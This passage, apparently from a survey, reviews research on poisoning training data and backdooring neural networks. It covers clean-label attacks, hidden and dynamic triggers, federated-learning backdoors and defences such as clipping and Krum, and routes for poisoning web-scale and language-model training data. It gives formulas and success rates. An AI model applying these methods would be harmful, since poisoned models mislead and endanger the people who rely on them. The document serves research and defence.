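Chen and colleagues thought this kind of attacker unrealistic. They argued that access to a company's model is hard to get, and that an attack built around one network may fail if the company retrains or replaces it. Their own attacker knows neither the network nor the training data, so a single dishonest or compromised member of a data-collection team could carry out the attack. To simulate the attacker's lack of knowledge, they split their face collection into separate parts for training, making poisons and testing. They also limited the attacker to a small number of images instead of a percentage of the data. Anthropic has since made a similar point about language models, whose training sets are so large that poisoning a fixed percentage of them would take an implausible number of examples.

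Gu and colleagues had also defended their stronger attacker as realistic. They wrote that limiting the attacker to a share of the data makes sense for models that are cheap to train, but that people often outsource the training of deep networks. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the victim. The greater threat is an insider for a firm with its own data team and the seller for a firm that buys its models.

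The attacker in the face-recognition experiments had little knowledge but still chose the name attached to each photograph. Many people who contribute training data can't choose its labels. Someone who releases a phone app, for example, doesn't decide whether the makers of a malware detector label it malicious.

### Varying knowledge and control separately

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, proposed describing every attacker along four dimensions, whose initials form the name FAIL:

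- Features: which properties of the input the attacker knows the model uses.
- Algorithm: what the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

They checked whether each earlier paper stated a limit on the attacker along a given dimension and tested the attack under that limit. BadNets stated what its attacker knew about the training data but did not test an attacker who knew less. This omission matters little when the attacker is a hired trainer, who normally receives the data unless the customer encrypts it.

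To measure the effect of each dimension, Suciu and colleagues built StingRay, a triggerless targeted attack. It takes examples from the class the attacker wants the target assigned to and gives them a few of the target's features, so that their labels should stay the same. The attacker makes the poisons with a stand-in model built from whatever they know, and the researchers then train the victim on them. The victims were a small image classifier and a copy of Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The table gives the success rates on the victims.

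| Limit on the attacker | Image classifier | Malware detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 50% |
| Knows only some features | 63–71% | 3–12% |
| Uses a different algorithm or settings | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Has only some of the training examples, or different ones | 62–69% | 21–29% |
| Can change only some features | 70–78% | 32% |

Hiding features protected the malware detector best. An attacker who knew 20% of them succeeded 3% of the time, but the stand-in model had predicted success in 79% of cases, so the attacker wouldn't know that the attack was likely to fail. Combining limits also lowered the success rate. An attacker who could change only the features in an app's manifest, about 40% of the total, and had a tenth of the training apps succeeded 16% of the time.

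For the image classifier, the limits made little difference. Each test had only 100 targets, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The image attacker also controlled the proportion of poison in each training batch, which is not one of FAIL's dimensions. The researchers delivered the poisons in extra batches to an already trained network and used the proportion that worked best. Someone contributing to another person's dataset would not normally have that control. FAIL also has no separate dimension for labels.

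Suciu and colleagues checked whether altered Android apps would keep their benign labels. They built 19,632 such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs. By then, VirusTotal had begun to flag the original apps behind 7,785 of them. Of the other 11,847 altered apps, 89% were still labeled benign. This suggests that an attacker can often predict a label without controlling it, at least when the changes are small.

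Limits on what the attacker could change were a greater obstacle in two other systems. One predicted which software flaws criminals would exploit, partly from posts on Twitter. The attacker could post tweets but not edit the public databases of flaws, and succeeded 6% of the time. The other system predicted which organisations would suffer data breaches. Attacks on it succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could influence fewer features.

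### How model libraries served their files

Gu and colleagues looked for ways an attacker could get a backdoored network into the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 39 networks in 2017. The list was a wiki, so an attacker could add a network or point an existing entry to a different file. The weights were usually stored on outside servers, and some of these might send them over unencrypted connections, which would let an attacker replace them during download. For one popular network, the published checksum didn't match the file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

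Caffe had a download script that compared checksums. But when Gu and colleagues tried it for the 2019 version of their paper, it failed on 22 of the 27 networks with description pages, so most users probably downloaded the files by hand. These failures, the missing checksums and the Keras bug they also found made a swapped file unlikely to be noticed. They recommended digital signatures, which let users confirm who released a file. Signatures would stop outsiders from replacing a network, but would not stop a dishonest publisher from signing a backdoored one.

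Model libraries have since grown much larger. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) cites a count of 1,699,968 models on Hugging Face, now the main site for sharing them. The site now scans uploads, but according to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), such scanners look for code that runs when a user loads the file, not for behaviour stored in the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reported that a test upload with a backdoor in its accompanying text settings passed the site's scan, and that files in GGUF, a common sharing format, still circulate without signatures.

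Attackers do use these libraries. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes finding four real malware samples in shared models and reporting them to Hugging Face. However, this is evidence of ordinary malicious software, not of a backdoor that a network learned in training.

### Poisoned data on the web

Many papers assumed that an attacker could get poisoned examples into a training set, for example by leaving them on the web for someone to collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether this would work in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

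Large image datasets often consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a listed domain name expires, anyone can buy it and serve different images to later users. One study found that, for at most $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. Another dataset had 0.1% of its images on expired domains on the day it was released, and those domains together cost less than $1,000.

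The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the expired domains that hosted them. To count such downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, served no pictures, and counted the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

This attacker controls the images but not the captions, so it has less power than an insider who can attach any label to an image. The researchers worked within this limit by choosing images whose captions already named the class they wanted. They replaced 1,000 such images in their own copy of LAION-400M, about 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model trained on it misclassified the chosen target 60% of the time.

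Volunteers usually undo malicious edits to Wikipedia quickly, but many training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia produces on a predictable schedule. An edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in it even if someone reverts the article afterwards. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated from past edits that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores account bans and limits on editing speed, so the real figure would almost certainly be much lower.

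They found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. In the dataset they could check most closely, one domain fitted the pattern, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. After they warned the maintainers, six datasets published checksums of their images. Rejecting every image that doesn't match its checksum stops the attack, but it also discards many harmless images. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the others.

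Language models learn largely from web pages, and attackers can sometimes add text to pages they don't own. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor or unsuitable text. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a training set would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, most of which would fail because the page has no comment section. The 0.13% figure may be too high, since a comment section doesn't guarantee that a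 stranger can post there. Advertisements did not work, because their content doesn't appear in the text that crawlers save.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl for state-linked propaganda and reported finding content from the Pravda and Glassbridge networks. The presence of this content in the archive doesn't mean that it survived filtering or changed a model.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced text from tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. Some of these tools trap a crawler in endless generated pages, and one, Poison Fountain, serves text and code with deliberate errors. Common Crawl contained 564 documents from three sites running such tools. Two thirds of the Poison Fountain code samples tested were faulty, but a standard filter kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. They also found one page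 from a crawler trap in FineWeb, a published training set for language models. These documents contain nonsense or errors rather than a trigger with a target label, but outsiders created them deliberately to spoil training data.

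## Poisons that carry correct labels

The backdoor attacks of 2017 that worked through training data used wrong labels, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit or one person's face under another's name. Anyone who looked at such an image could see the mistake and delete it. A dataset of 600,000 photographs is probably too large to check by eye, but a program can choose which images to check. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes such as dogs, ships and frogs. They added triggers to 100 training images, most of them mislabelled. Then they trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to find the training images whose labels had the lowest predicted probability. The lowest 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images. About 80 remained in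 the data, but a defender who noticed the same corner pattern on the 20 mislabelled images could search for it in the rest.

To use wrong labels, an attacker must also be able to choose the labels, and many people who contribute data can't. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, gives both reasons for the interest in clean-label attacks, whose training examples look correctly labelled to a human. The earliest clean-label attacks against deep networks used no trigger, and clean-label backdoors came slightly later.

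### Changing a single training image

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, mainly wanted to explain why a network makes a given prediction. Their tool came from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if a training image were slightly different, without retraining the model:

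$$\mathcal{I} = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{test}, \hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The factor on the right describes how changing the pixels $x$ of the training image $z$ changes the gradient that this image contributes to training. $H$ is the large table of second derivatives that made earlier poisoning attacks require so much computation, and its inverse turns the change in gradient into a change in the trained weights $\hat\theta$. The factor on the left turns the change in weights into a change in the loss on the test image. An attacker can shift each pixel in the direction that raises this loss, retrain, and repeat. Koh and Liang avoided writing out $H$ by using approximations that need only its product with a vector.

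They tested the attack on Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They kept every layer fixed except the last, which they trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 pictures of each. The resulting model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of the 591, they tried to cause an error by altering one of the 1,800 training images, and succeeded for 335, or 57%. Altering two training images worked for 77% of the test images, and altering ten worked for all but one.

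The changes were too small to see. Koh and Liang required each altered image to match the original when rounded to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Taken literally, this means that saving the altered image as such a file would erase the changes, so the experiment is better evidence of how sensitive the network was than of a usable attack. The changes were much larger in feature space, which consists of the numbers a network computes for an input in a late layer, just before classifying it. Relative to the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, a poison moved by less than 1% in pixels but by about 100% in feature space.

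Ambiguous training images were especially effective as poisons. Koh and Liang changed the network's answer on 16 of 30 pictures of Koh's dog by altering one training photograph that showed both a dog and a fish. They expected the attack to be harder with more training examples.

### Colliding with the target in feature space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, moved the poison through feature space deliberately. Their attacker chooses a target image $t$, such as a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that the network should mistake it for, such as a dog. The poison $p$ is the solution to

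$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

where $f(x)$ gives the features of image $x$. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's, and the second is small when its pixels are close to the base image's. The number $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The method alternates between changing the pixels to bring the features closer to the target's and moving the pixels part of the way back towards the base image. The finished poison still looks like a dog, so an honest person labels it "dog".

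A network with two features, $u$ and $v$, shows why a correctly labeled poison can work. Suppose its last layer separates the classes with a straight line, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. The training set has dogs at (0, 0) and (0, 4) and fish at (4, 0) and (4, 2), so the best line is vertical, at $u = 2$. The target is a fish at (3, 3.5), which this line classifies correctly. The attacker then adds a poison at (3, 4) with the label "dog". The old line would classify this poison as a fish, so training tilts the line by about 37 degrees, and it now passes through (1.25, 0) and (4.25, 4). At the target's height, $v = 3.5$, the new line is at $u = 3.875$, so the target is classified as a dog. All four original examples are still classified correctly.

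Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target and a single poisoned image in the training data. Every attack succeeded, and the network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The network's decision boundary rotated by an average of 23 degrees. They also succeeded every time with changes of at most two brightness levels per pixel, which would survive saving the image.

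The researchers warned that a perfect success rate isn't possible in general. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and 1,801 training examples, including the poison. With more weights than examples and no duplicate images, training can fit every example, however awkwardly placed. The attack also succeeded on all 100 targets they tried after adding cats as a third class, but this doesn't show that it would work as well with more examples than weights, because the layer then had 6,144 weights and about 2,700 training images.

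### When the victim retrains every layer

The dog-and-fish attacks depended on a fixed feature space. Shafahi and colleagues next attacked a small CIFAR-10 network that was pretrained on clean data but whose layers could all change during retraining. A single poisoned frog image did not make the network misclassify an airplane. The poison exploited flaws in how the early layers computed features, and retraining corrected those flaws, so the poison's features moved back among those of the other frogs. The airplane's features stayed with its own class, and the decision boundary hardly moved.

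To make the poison and the target harder to separate, the researchers used many different base images and blended a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity before optimising it. The network often failed to find features that distinguished the target from all the poisons at once. The target's features then moved into the wrong class along with those of the poisons, while the decision boundary again barely moved.

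With 50 poisons, equal to 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It made the network classify airplanes as frogs 53% of the time when the targets were chosen at random, and 70% of the time when they were the 50 airplanes that the network had recognised with the least confidence. However, blending a copy of the target into the poisons makes the manipulation easier to notice. Shafahi and colleagues considered the copy often hard to recognise at 30% opacity in such small pictures, but noticeable at 50%.

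Their attacker also needs to know the victim's network, because two images with nearly the same features in one network may have quite different features in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues dealt with this in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) by surrounding the target with poisons instead of colliding with it. In the two-feature example, the attacker could use poison dogs at (2.5, 5) and (3.5, 2). Neither is very close to the target, but the target lies halfway between them, so any straight line that puts both poisons on the dog side puts the target there too.

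Zhu and colleagues proved the general rule. Every linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label also gives it to the target exactly when the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The set of all such averages is a shape called a convex polytope. The attack tries to place the target inside this shape in several substitute networks at once:

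$$\min \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| \phi^{(i)}(x_t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} \phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)}) \right\|^2}{\left\| \phi^{(i)}(x_t) \right\|^2}$$

Here $\phi^{(i)}$ gives the features in the $i$-th of $m$ networks, $x_t$ is the target, $x_p^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th of $k$ poisons, and the $c_j^{(i)}$ are the weights of the average. The weights can differ between networks, so the target may lie in a different part of the shape in each. The method also limits how much each poison can differ from its original image and randomly switches off neurons in the substitute networks to make them more varied.

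In the experiments, the victim adapted a trained network using 500 images, five of which were poison ships meant to make it classify a frog as a ship. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded about half the time or more against most types of network, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. When the victim retrained every layer, the attack almost never worked until Zhu and colleagues applied the objective to several layers at once. It then succeeded more than 60% of the time against types of network the attacker had used to make the poisons, but remained weak against GoogLeNet, which has a rather different design. The researchers chose training settings that made the victims fit the 500 images very closely, which helps the attacker.

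### Networks trained from scratch

All these victims started with a network that had already learned useful features. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so the attacker has no settled feature space to aim at. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) therefore returns to treating poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another, but simulates far fewer training steps than Muñoz-González and colleagues did. It takes a partly trained network, runs two training steps on data that include the poisons, and measures how close the network is to giving the target the wrong label. It then adjusts the poisons' pixels to bring the network closer to that error.

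Two steps were enough partly because numerical errors build up over longer runs. Huang and colleagues also argued that a poison tuned to one long training run would fit that run too closely. The victim's starting weights and the order of its training images are random, so the attacker needs poisons that work in many runs. MetaPoison therefore averages over 24 networks at different stages of training. Between adjustments to the poisons, it trains each network a little further. A network that reaches the last stage is restarted with new random weights.

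Huang and colleagues presented MetaPoison as the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. They slightly changed the colours and brightness of 500 training images, 1% of CIFAR-10, and the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Poisons made by feature collision never succeeded in their from-scratch test. When the victim started from a trained network, about 25 MetaPoison images were enough for a 100% success rate, without any blended copy of the target. The poisons were not close to the target in feature space, which may help them avoid defences that compare each training example with its nearest neighbours.

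They also tried Google Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing how. Poisoning 0.5% of the data gave a success rate of just over 15%. In another experiment, the attacker altered images from the target's own class so that the network would stop recognising the target, as someone might do with photographs of themselves. This worked in 100% of attempts with birds and 95% with airplanes, but it required poisoning 10% of the training set, which in CIFAR-10 is every training image in the target's class.

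MetaPoison needed about six hours on a graphics processor to make 500 poisons for CIFAR-10. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, estimated that it would take more than 500 days of processor time for ImageNet. They replaced the simulated training steps with a cheaper calculation. An attacker who could use wrong labels would simply add the target to the training data with the label they wanted. Training on that example would produce a gradient, which sets the direction in which the weights move. *Witches' Brew* alters correctly labelled images so that, together, they produce a gradient in nearly the same direction:

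$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \|g_p\|}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_w \, \ell(t, y'; w), \qquad g_p = \sum_{j=1}^{P} \nabla_w \, \ell(b_j + \delta_j, y_j; w)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $w$ is the network's weights, and $g_t$ is the gradient for the target image $t$ with the attacker's label $y'$. The gradient $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients for the $P$ poisons, each an ordinary image $b_j$ with a small change $\delta_j$ and its correct label $y_j$. The attacker adjusts the changes to minimize $\mathcal{B}$, which is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The formula leaves out the gradients' lengths because they vary greatly during training.

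The attacker calculates $\mathcal{B}$ for one trained network whose weights stay fixed. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients remain aligned throughout the victim's training, and the training steps are small enough, each step also lowers the attacker's loss. But poisons made for one set of weights are not guaranteed to stay aligned in a new network. In the case the researchers plotted, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training for a poisoned network, but not for a clean one.

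Victims often crop or flip their training images at random. Such data augmentation cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5% in one test, but the rate recovered to 91.3% when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons. The next table compares *Witches' Brew* with other attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the data poisoned. It includes Bullseye Polytope, a 2020 successor to the convex polytope attack. Geiping and colleagues put the original objectives of the two feature-space methods into their own procedure.

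| Method | Success on a 6-layer network, up to 32 brightness levels changed | Success on an 18-layer network, up to 16 levels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (*Witches' Brew*) | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Bullseye Polytope objective | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Feature collision objective | 52.5% | 1.3% |
| MetaPoison | 35.0% | 42.5% |

Feature collision therefore did work against a network trained from scratch, but only the shallow one, where the attacker could also make larger changes. Each figure comes from ten targets, with eight newly trained networks per target, so differences of a few points mean little. *Witches' Brew* had an average success rate between 30% and 41% on a common benchmark with smaller changes and three types of network.

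On ImageNet, the attack took less than four hours of processor time. It altered 0.05% of the training images by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, and an 18-layer network trained from scratch misclassified the target 80% of the time. Even when the attack used twice as many poisons and changed pixels by up to 32 levels, Google's service ranked the attacker's label first in only one of five runs, though the label was among its top five answers every time.

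### Backdoors without wrong labels

A triggerless attack requires new poisons for each target. Turner and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would work on any image but used only correct labels. The obvious method, stamping the trigger on images that already belong to the target class, such as birds labelled "bird", barely worked. Even when a quarter of the images in the target class had the trigger, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise the birds by their shape and feathers, so learning the trigger added little.

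They therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger, using one of two methods. The first used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The second used an adversarial perturbation, a small change calculated to make a separately trained classifier misclassify the image. They limited the size of this change to 300, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a change of this size spread evenly would alter each by about five levels out of 255. With 75 images altered this way, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half the classes. The original attack, which used wrong labels, was already very effective with the same number of images.

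The adversarial perturbations worked better than the blending. Turner and colleagues suggested that blended images were blurry and had few clear features of any class, so the network learned to use the trigger only when an image had few other useful features. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn to rely on the trigger despite conflicting features, as it must when the attacker later puts the trigger on a picture of a ship. In a related test, a little random noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker. Throughout training, the network's loss on the poisoned images also stayed high when the researchers removed the trigger, which suggests that it had learned little about those images besides the trigger.

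The original trigger was a conspicuous black-and-white square in one corner, and random cropping and flipping made it almost useless. Turner and colleagues put a faint version in all four corners so that at least part of it would always remain visible. This version of the attack needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. An attacker could then use the fully visible pattern on the finished network, where it worked almost always whenever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time.

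A careful inspector might still notice the faint pattern. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data altogether by adapting feature collision. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify any coffee pot with a small coloured patch as a dog. They paste the patch on a picture of a coffee pot to get $\tilde{s}$, choose a picture of a dog $d$, and look for a poison $z$ that solves

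$$\arg\min_z \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - d\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

The condition on the right keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the dog picture, usually 16 levels out of 255. The victim receives the poison, which looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", and never sees the patched coffee pot. A single poison might work only for that coffee pot with the patch in that position, so Saha and colleagues made many poisons together. At each step they patched a new random set of source pictures at random positions, paired each poison with a patched picture near it in feature space, and moved each pair closer together.

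The researchers tested the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes. The victim trained the last layer of a network on 800 clean images of each class and 100 poisons. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture. On source images with the patch, a clean network was 98.7% accurate and a poisoned one 43.7%. The poisoned network was 98.2% accurate on ordinary images. When the researchers made the poisons as in BadNets, accuracy on patched source images was 42.4%, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly weaker. However, the poisons made up a large share of the target class, about one image in nine.

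As with other feature-space attacks, the result depended on how much of the network the victim retrained. In a version based on an earlier layer, the model classified 50.4% of patched images correctly when the victim retrained only the last layer, and 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three. With 20 classes, the patch made the model assign images to the target class 69.3% of the time when they came from one chosen class, but only 30.7% of the time when they could come from any class. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) reported that Saha and colleagues' attack doesn't work on networks trained from scratch. They developed one that does, using the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew*.

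According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors generally need more poisoned images than backdoors with wrong labels, and still succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022) reports that the effectiveness of earlier clean-label attacks also depended on knowing the whole training set. It describes an attack that needs only representative examples of the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training data.

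### Triggers that vary

Correct labels help a poison get past someone inspecting the data, but a defender may have only the finished network from which to work out the trigger. Many defences of the time assumed that a trigger had one fixed pattern in one fixed place. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) designed backdoors that break this assumption. These attacks again involve changing labels, and the attacker usually controls the training.

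In the simplest version, the attacker adds a small patch of random pixels at a random position in each image. The network learns to assign the target label to any image with such a patch in an allowed region. An attacker with several target labels gives each its own region. The second version trains a generator, a network that produces images, to make the patches while the classifier learns to respond to them. The third also gives the generator the target label as an input, so patches for different labels can appear in the same places. All three had success rates of about 100%. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy on clean images was at least 92.0%, compared with 92.4% for a network without a backdoor.

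The "dynamic" triggers worked well only in a limited set of positions. The third version normally used four possible positions and still worked with 16, but clean accuracy and attack success both dropped significantly when the patch could appear anywhere. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked perfectly only when at least 30% of the training data had triggers.

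Salem and colleagues tested two defences that examine a finished network, Neural Cleanse and ABS, and both classified every backdoored network as clean. The varying trigger may not be the only reason, because the test networks had a backdoor for every label, which the researchers thought also made detection harder. A third defence, MNTD, trains classifiers to recognise backdoored networks instead of looking for a fixed pattern, and between 74% and 98% of its classifiers caught the new backdoors. When the attacker trained one of the backdoored networks to fool a similar classifier, only one of MNTD's 50 classifiers detected it.

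Any of these patches could still work on many different images. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, removed that regularity as well. Their generator makes a different trigger for each input, and the training teaches the network to ignore a trigger made for one image when it appears on another. Defenders who search for a single change that sends many images to the same label assume that one pattern will work on every input, and this attack breaks that assumption. A defender who finds one triggered image can't confirm the backdoor by copying its trigger onto others.

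## Backdoors in shared models, federated learning and language

Most of the attacks described so far targeted image classifiers, and the attacker's poisoned images or altered weights reached the model largely intact. From 2018, researchers tried settings where attacks were harder. In federated learning, a server averages the attacker's contribution with those of many honest participants. Someone who downloads a pretrained model usually retrains it, which can erase a backdoor. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker can't blend a faint trigger into a sentence as they could with a photograph.

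### One participant among many

Federated learning lets phones, for example, train a shared next-word predictor without sending anyone's messages to a server. In each round, the server sends the current model to randomly chosen participants, who train it locally and send back the changes to its weights, called updates. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a form of encryption that lets the server see only the combined result.

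A participant who simply trains on poisoned data has little effect, because the honest updates drown out theirs. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, calculated how much a single participant would have to enlarge an update to overcome this. The server's rule is

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i - G^t)$$

where $G^t$ is the shared model in round $t$, $n$ is the total number of participants, $m$ is the number chosen for the round, and $L_i$ is the model that participant $i$ has after local training. The server's learning rate, $\eta$, sets how far the shared model moves.

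Suppose participant $m$ is the attacker and wants the next shared model to be a backdoored model $X$. Late in training, the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out, so their sum is close to zero. The rule then reduces to $X \approx G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}(L_m - G^t)$, and solving for the attacker's submission gives

$$L_m \approx G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G^t)$$

The attacker therefore multiplies the change by $n/\eta$, which is 100 with 100 participants and a learning rate of 1. If one weight is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.53 in the backdoored one, an ordinary update would move it by only 0.0003. The attacker instead submits 3.50, a change of 3.00. The server divides this change by 100, so the weight moves to 0.53 if the honest changes to it add up to zero. If they add up to 0.20, it ends at 0.532.

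Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated participants, who trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The attacker wanted it to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes or cars in front of a striped wall. These are semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a property that some unaltered inputs already have. After the attacker took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time, and accuracy on the main task did not change. The success rate then declined gradually as honest participants continued training. The researchers measured it on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so the results are weak evidence of how well the backdoor would work on other green cars.

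They also trained a word predictor on the posts of about 80,000 Reddit users, and made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Attackers who controlled eight users, or 0.01%, achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. For a similar result with ordinary data poisoning, the paper's introduction gives a figure of 400 users, while its results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000. Both are far more than the eight needed when attackers scaled their updates. Backdoors inserted in very early rounds quickly disappeared, but those inserted in late rounds lasted a long time.

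### The dispute over clipping and rare inputs

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, also enlarged one participant's update, but only the part that served the attack. They aimed to make the model classify one unaltered image of a sandal as a sneaker, which is targeted misclassification without a trigger rather than a backdoor. With ten participants, the shared model assigned high confidence to the wrong label after three rounds. Poisoning the data without enlarging the update had no effect, even with 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal image.

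The two groups criticised each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that replacing the whole model doesn't work until training has nearly finished. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' own tests partly support this, since early backdoors soon faded. In a later version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected that the sandal attack needs the attacker to take part in every round. In the main experiment, all ten participants, including the attacker, did so.

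They agreed that some proposed defences were weak. Krum, for example, compares the updates and uses only the one closest to its neighbours. It was meant to stop participants who try to ruin the model, whose updates tend to look unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues made their update resemble the honest ones, and Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds. In those rounds, honest updates could not dilute the attacker's because Krum used it alone. Taking the median of each weight's changes also failed to stop the sandal attack. In the Reddit experiment, using the median lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack.

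Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tried a simpler defence, which limits the size of each update. If $\Delta$ is an update and $\|\Delta\|$ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), the server replaces it with

$$\frac{\Delta}{\max(1, \|\Delta\|/M)}$$

Norm clipping shrinks any update longer than $M$ to length $M$. This hinders an attacker who depends on scaling up a malicious update. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, each round had 30 participants, so the attacker had to multiply the change by about 30. With $M = 3$, the change before scaling could have a length of only 0.1, which made a backdoor hard to insert. Clipping rarely affected honest updates, since 90% of them were shorter than 2 in most rounds.

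The 3,383 participants each had samples of their own handwriting, and the attacker wanted the model to read the 7s of 30 selected writers as 1s. A limit of 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. A limit of 5 did not do so, but adding a little random noise to the result helped. Without a defence, the attack became less effective when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of participants. Sun and colleagues noted that a real system might have 10 million phones or more, so 1% would be at least 100,000 phones.

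These results are more favourable to the defender than those of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who also tested clipping and noise. In their word predictor, the attack still worked for some sentences when attackers made up 5% of a round, and limits strict enough to stop it greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Sun and colleagues also let honest participants keep correctly labelled examples of the 7s under attack, and training on these could repair the damage, whereas in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' car experiment only the attacker had pictures with the chosen feature.

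In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) attacked federated learning using inputs that honest participants were unlikely to have, which they called edge cases. In one experiment, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains many airplanes but none of Southwest's, so honest participants' training rarely corrected the error. The attacker sent an update once every ten rounds, keeping each within the server's size limit, instead of replacing the model at once.

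With careful tuning, this attack got past all five defences that Wang and colleagues tested, including clipping, Krum and weak noise. In the airplane experiment, a simpler version in which the attacker only changed the training data got past clipping but not Krum. Stronger noise stopped the backdoor but also reduced accuracy. When honest participants held half of the Southwest pictures with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly effective.

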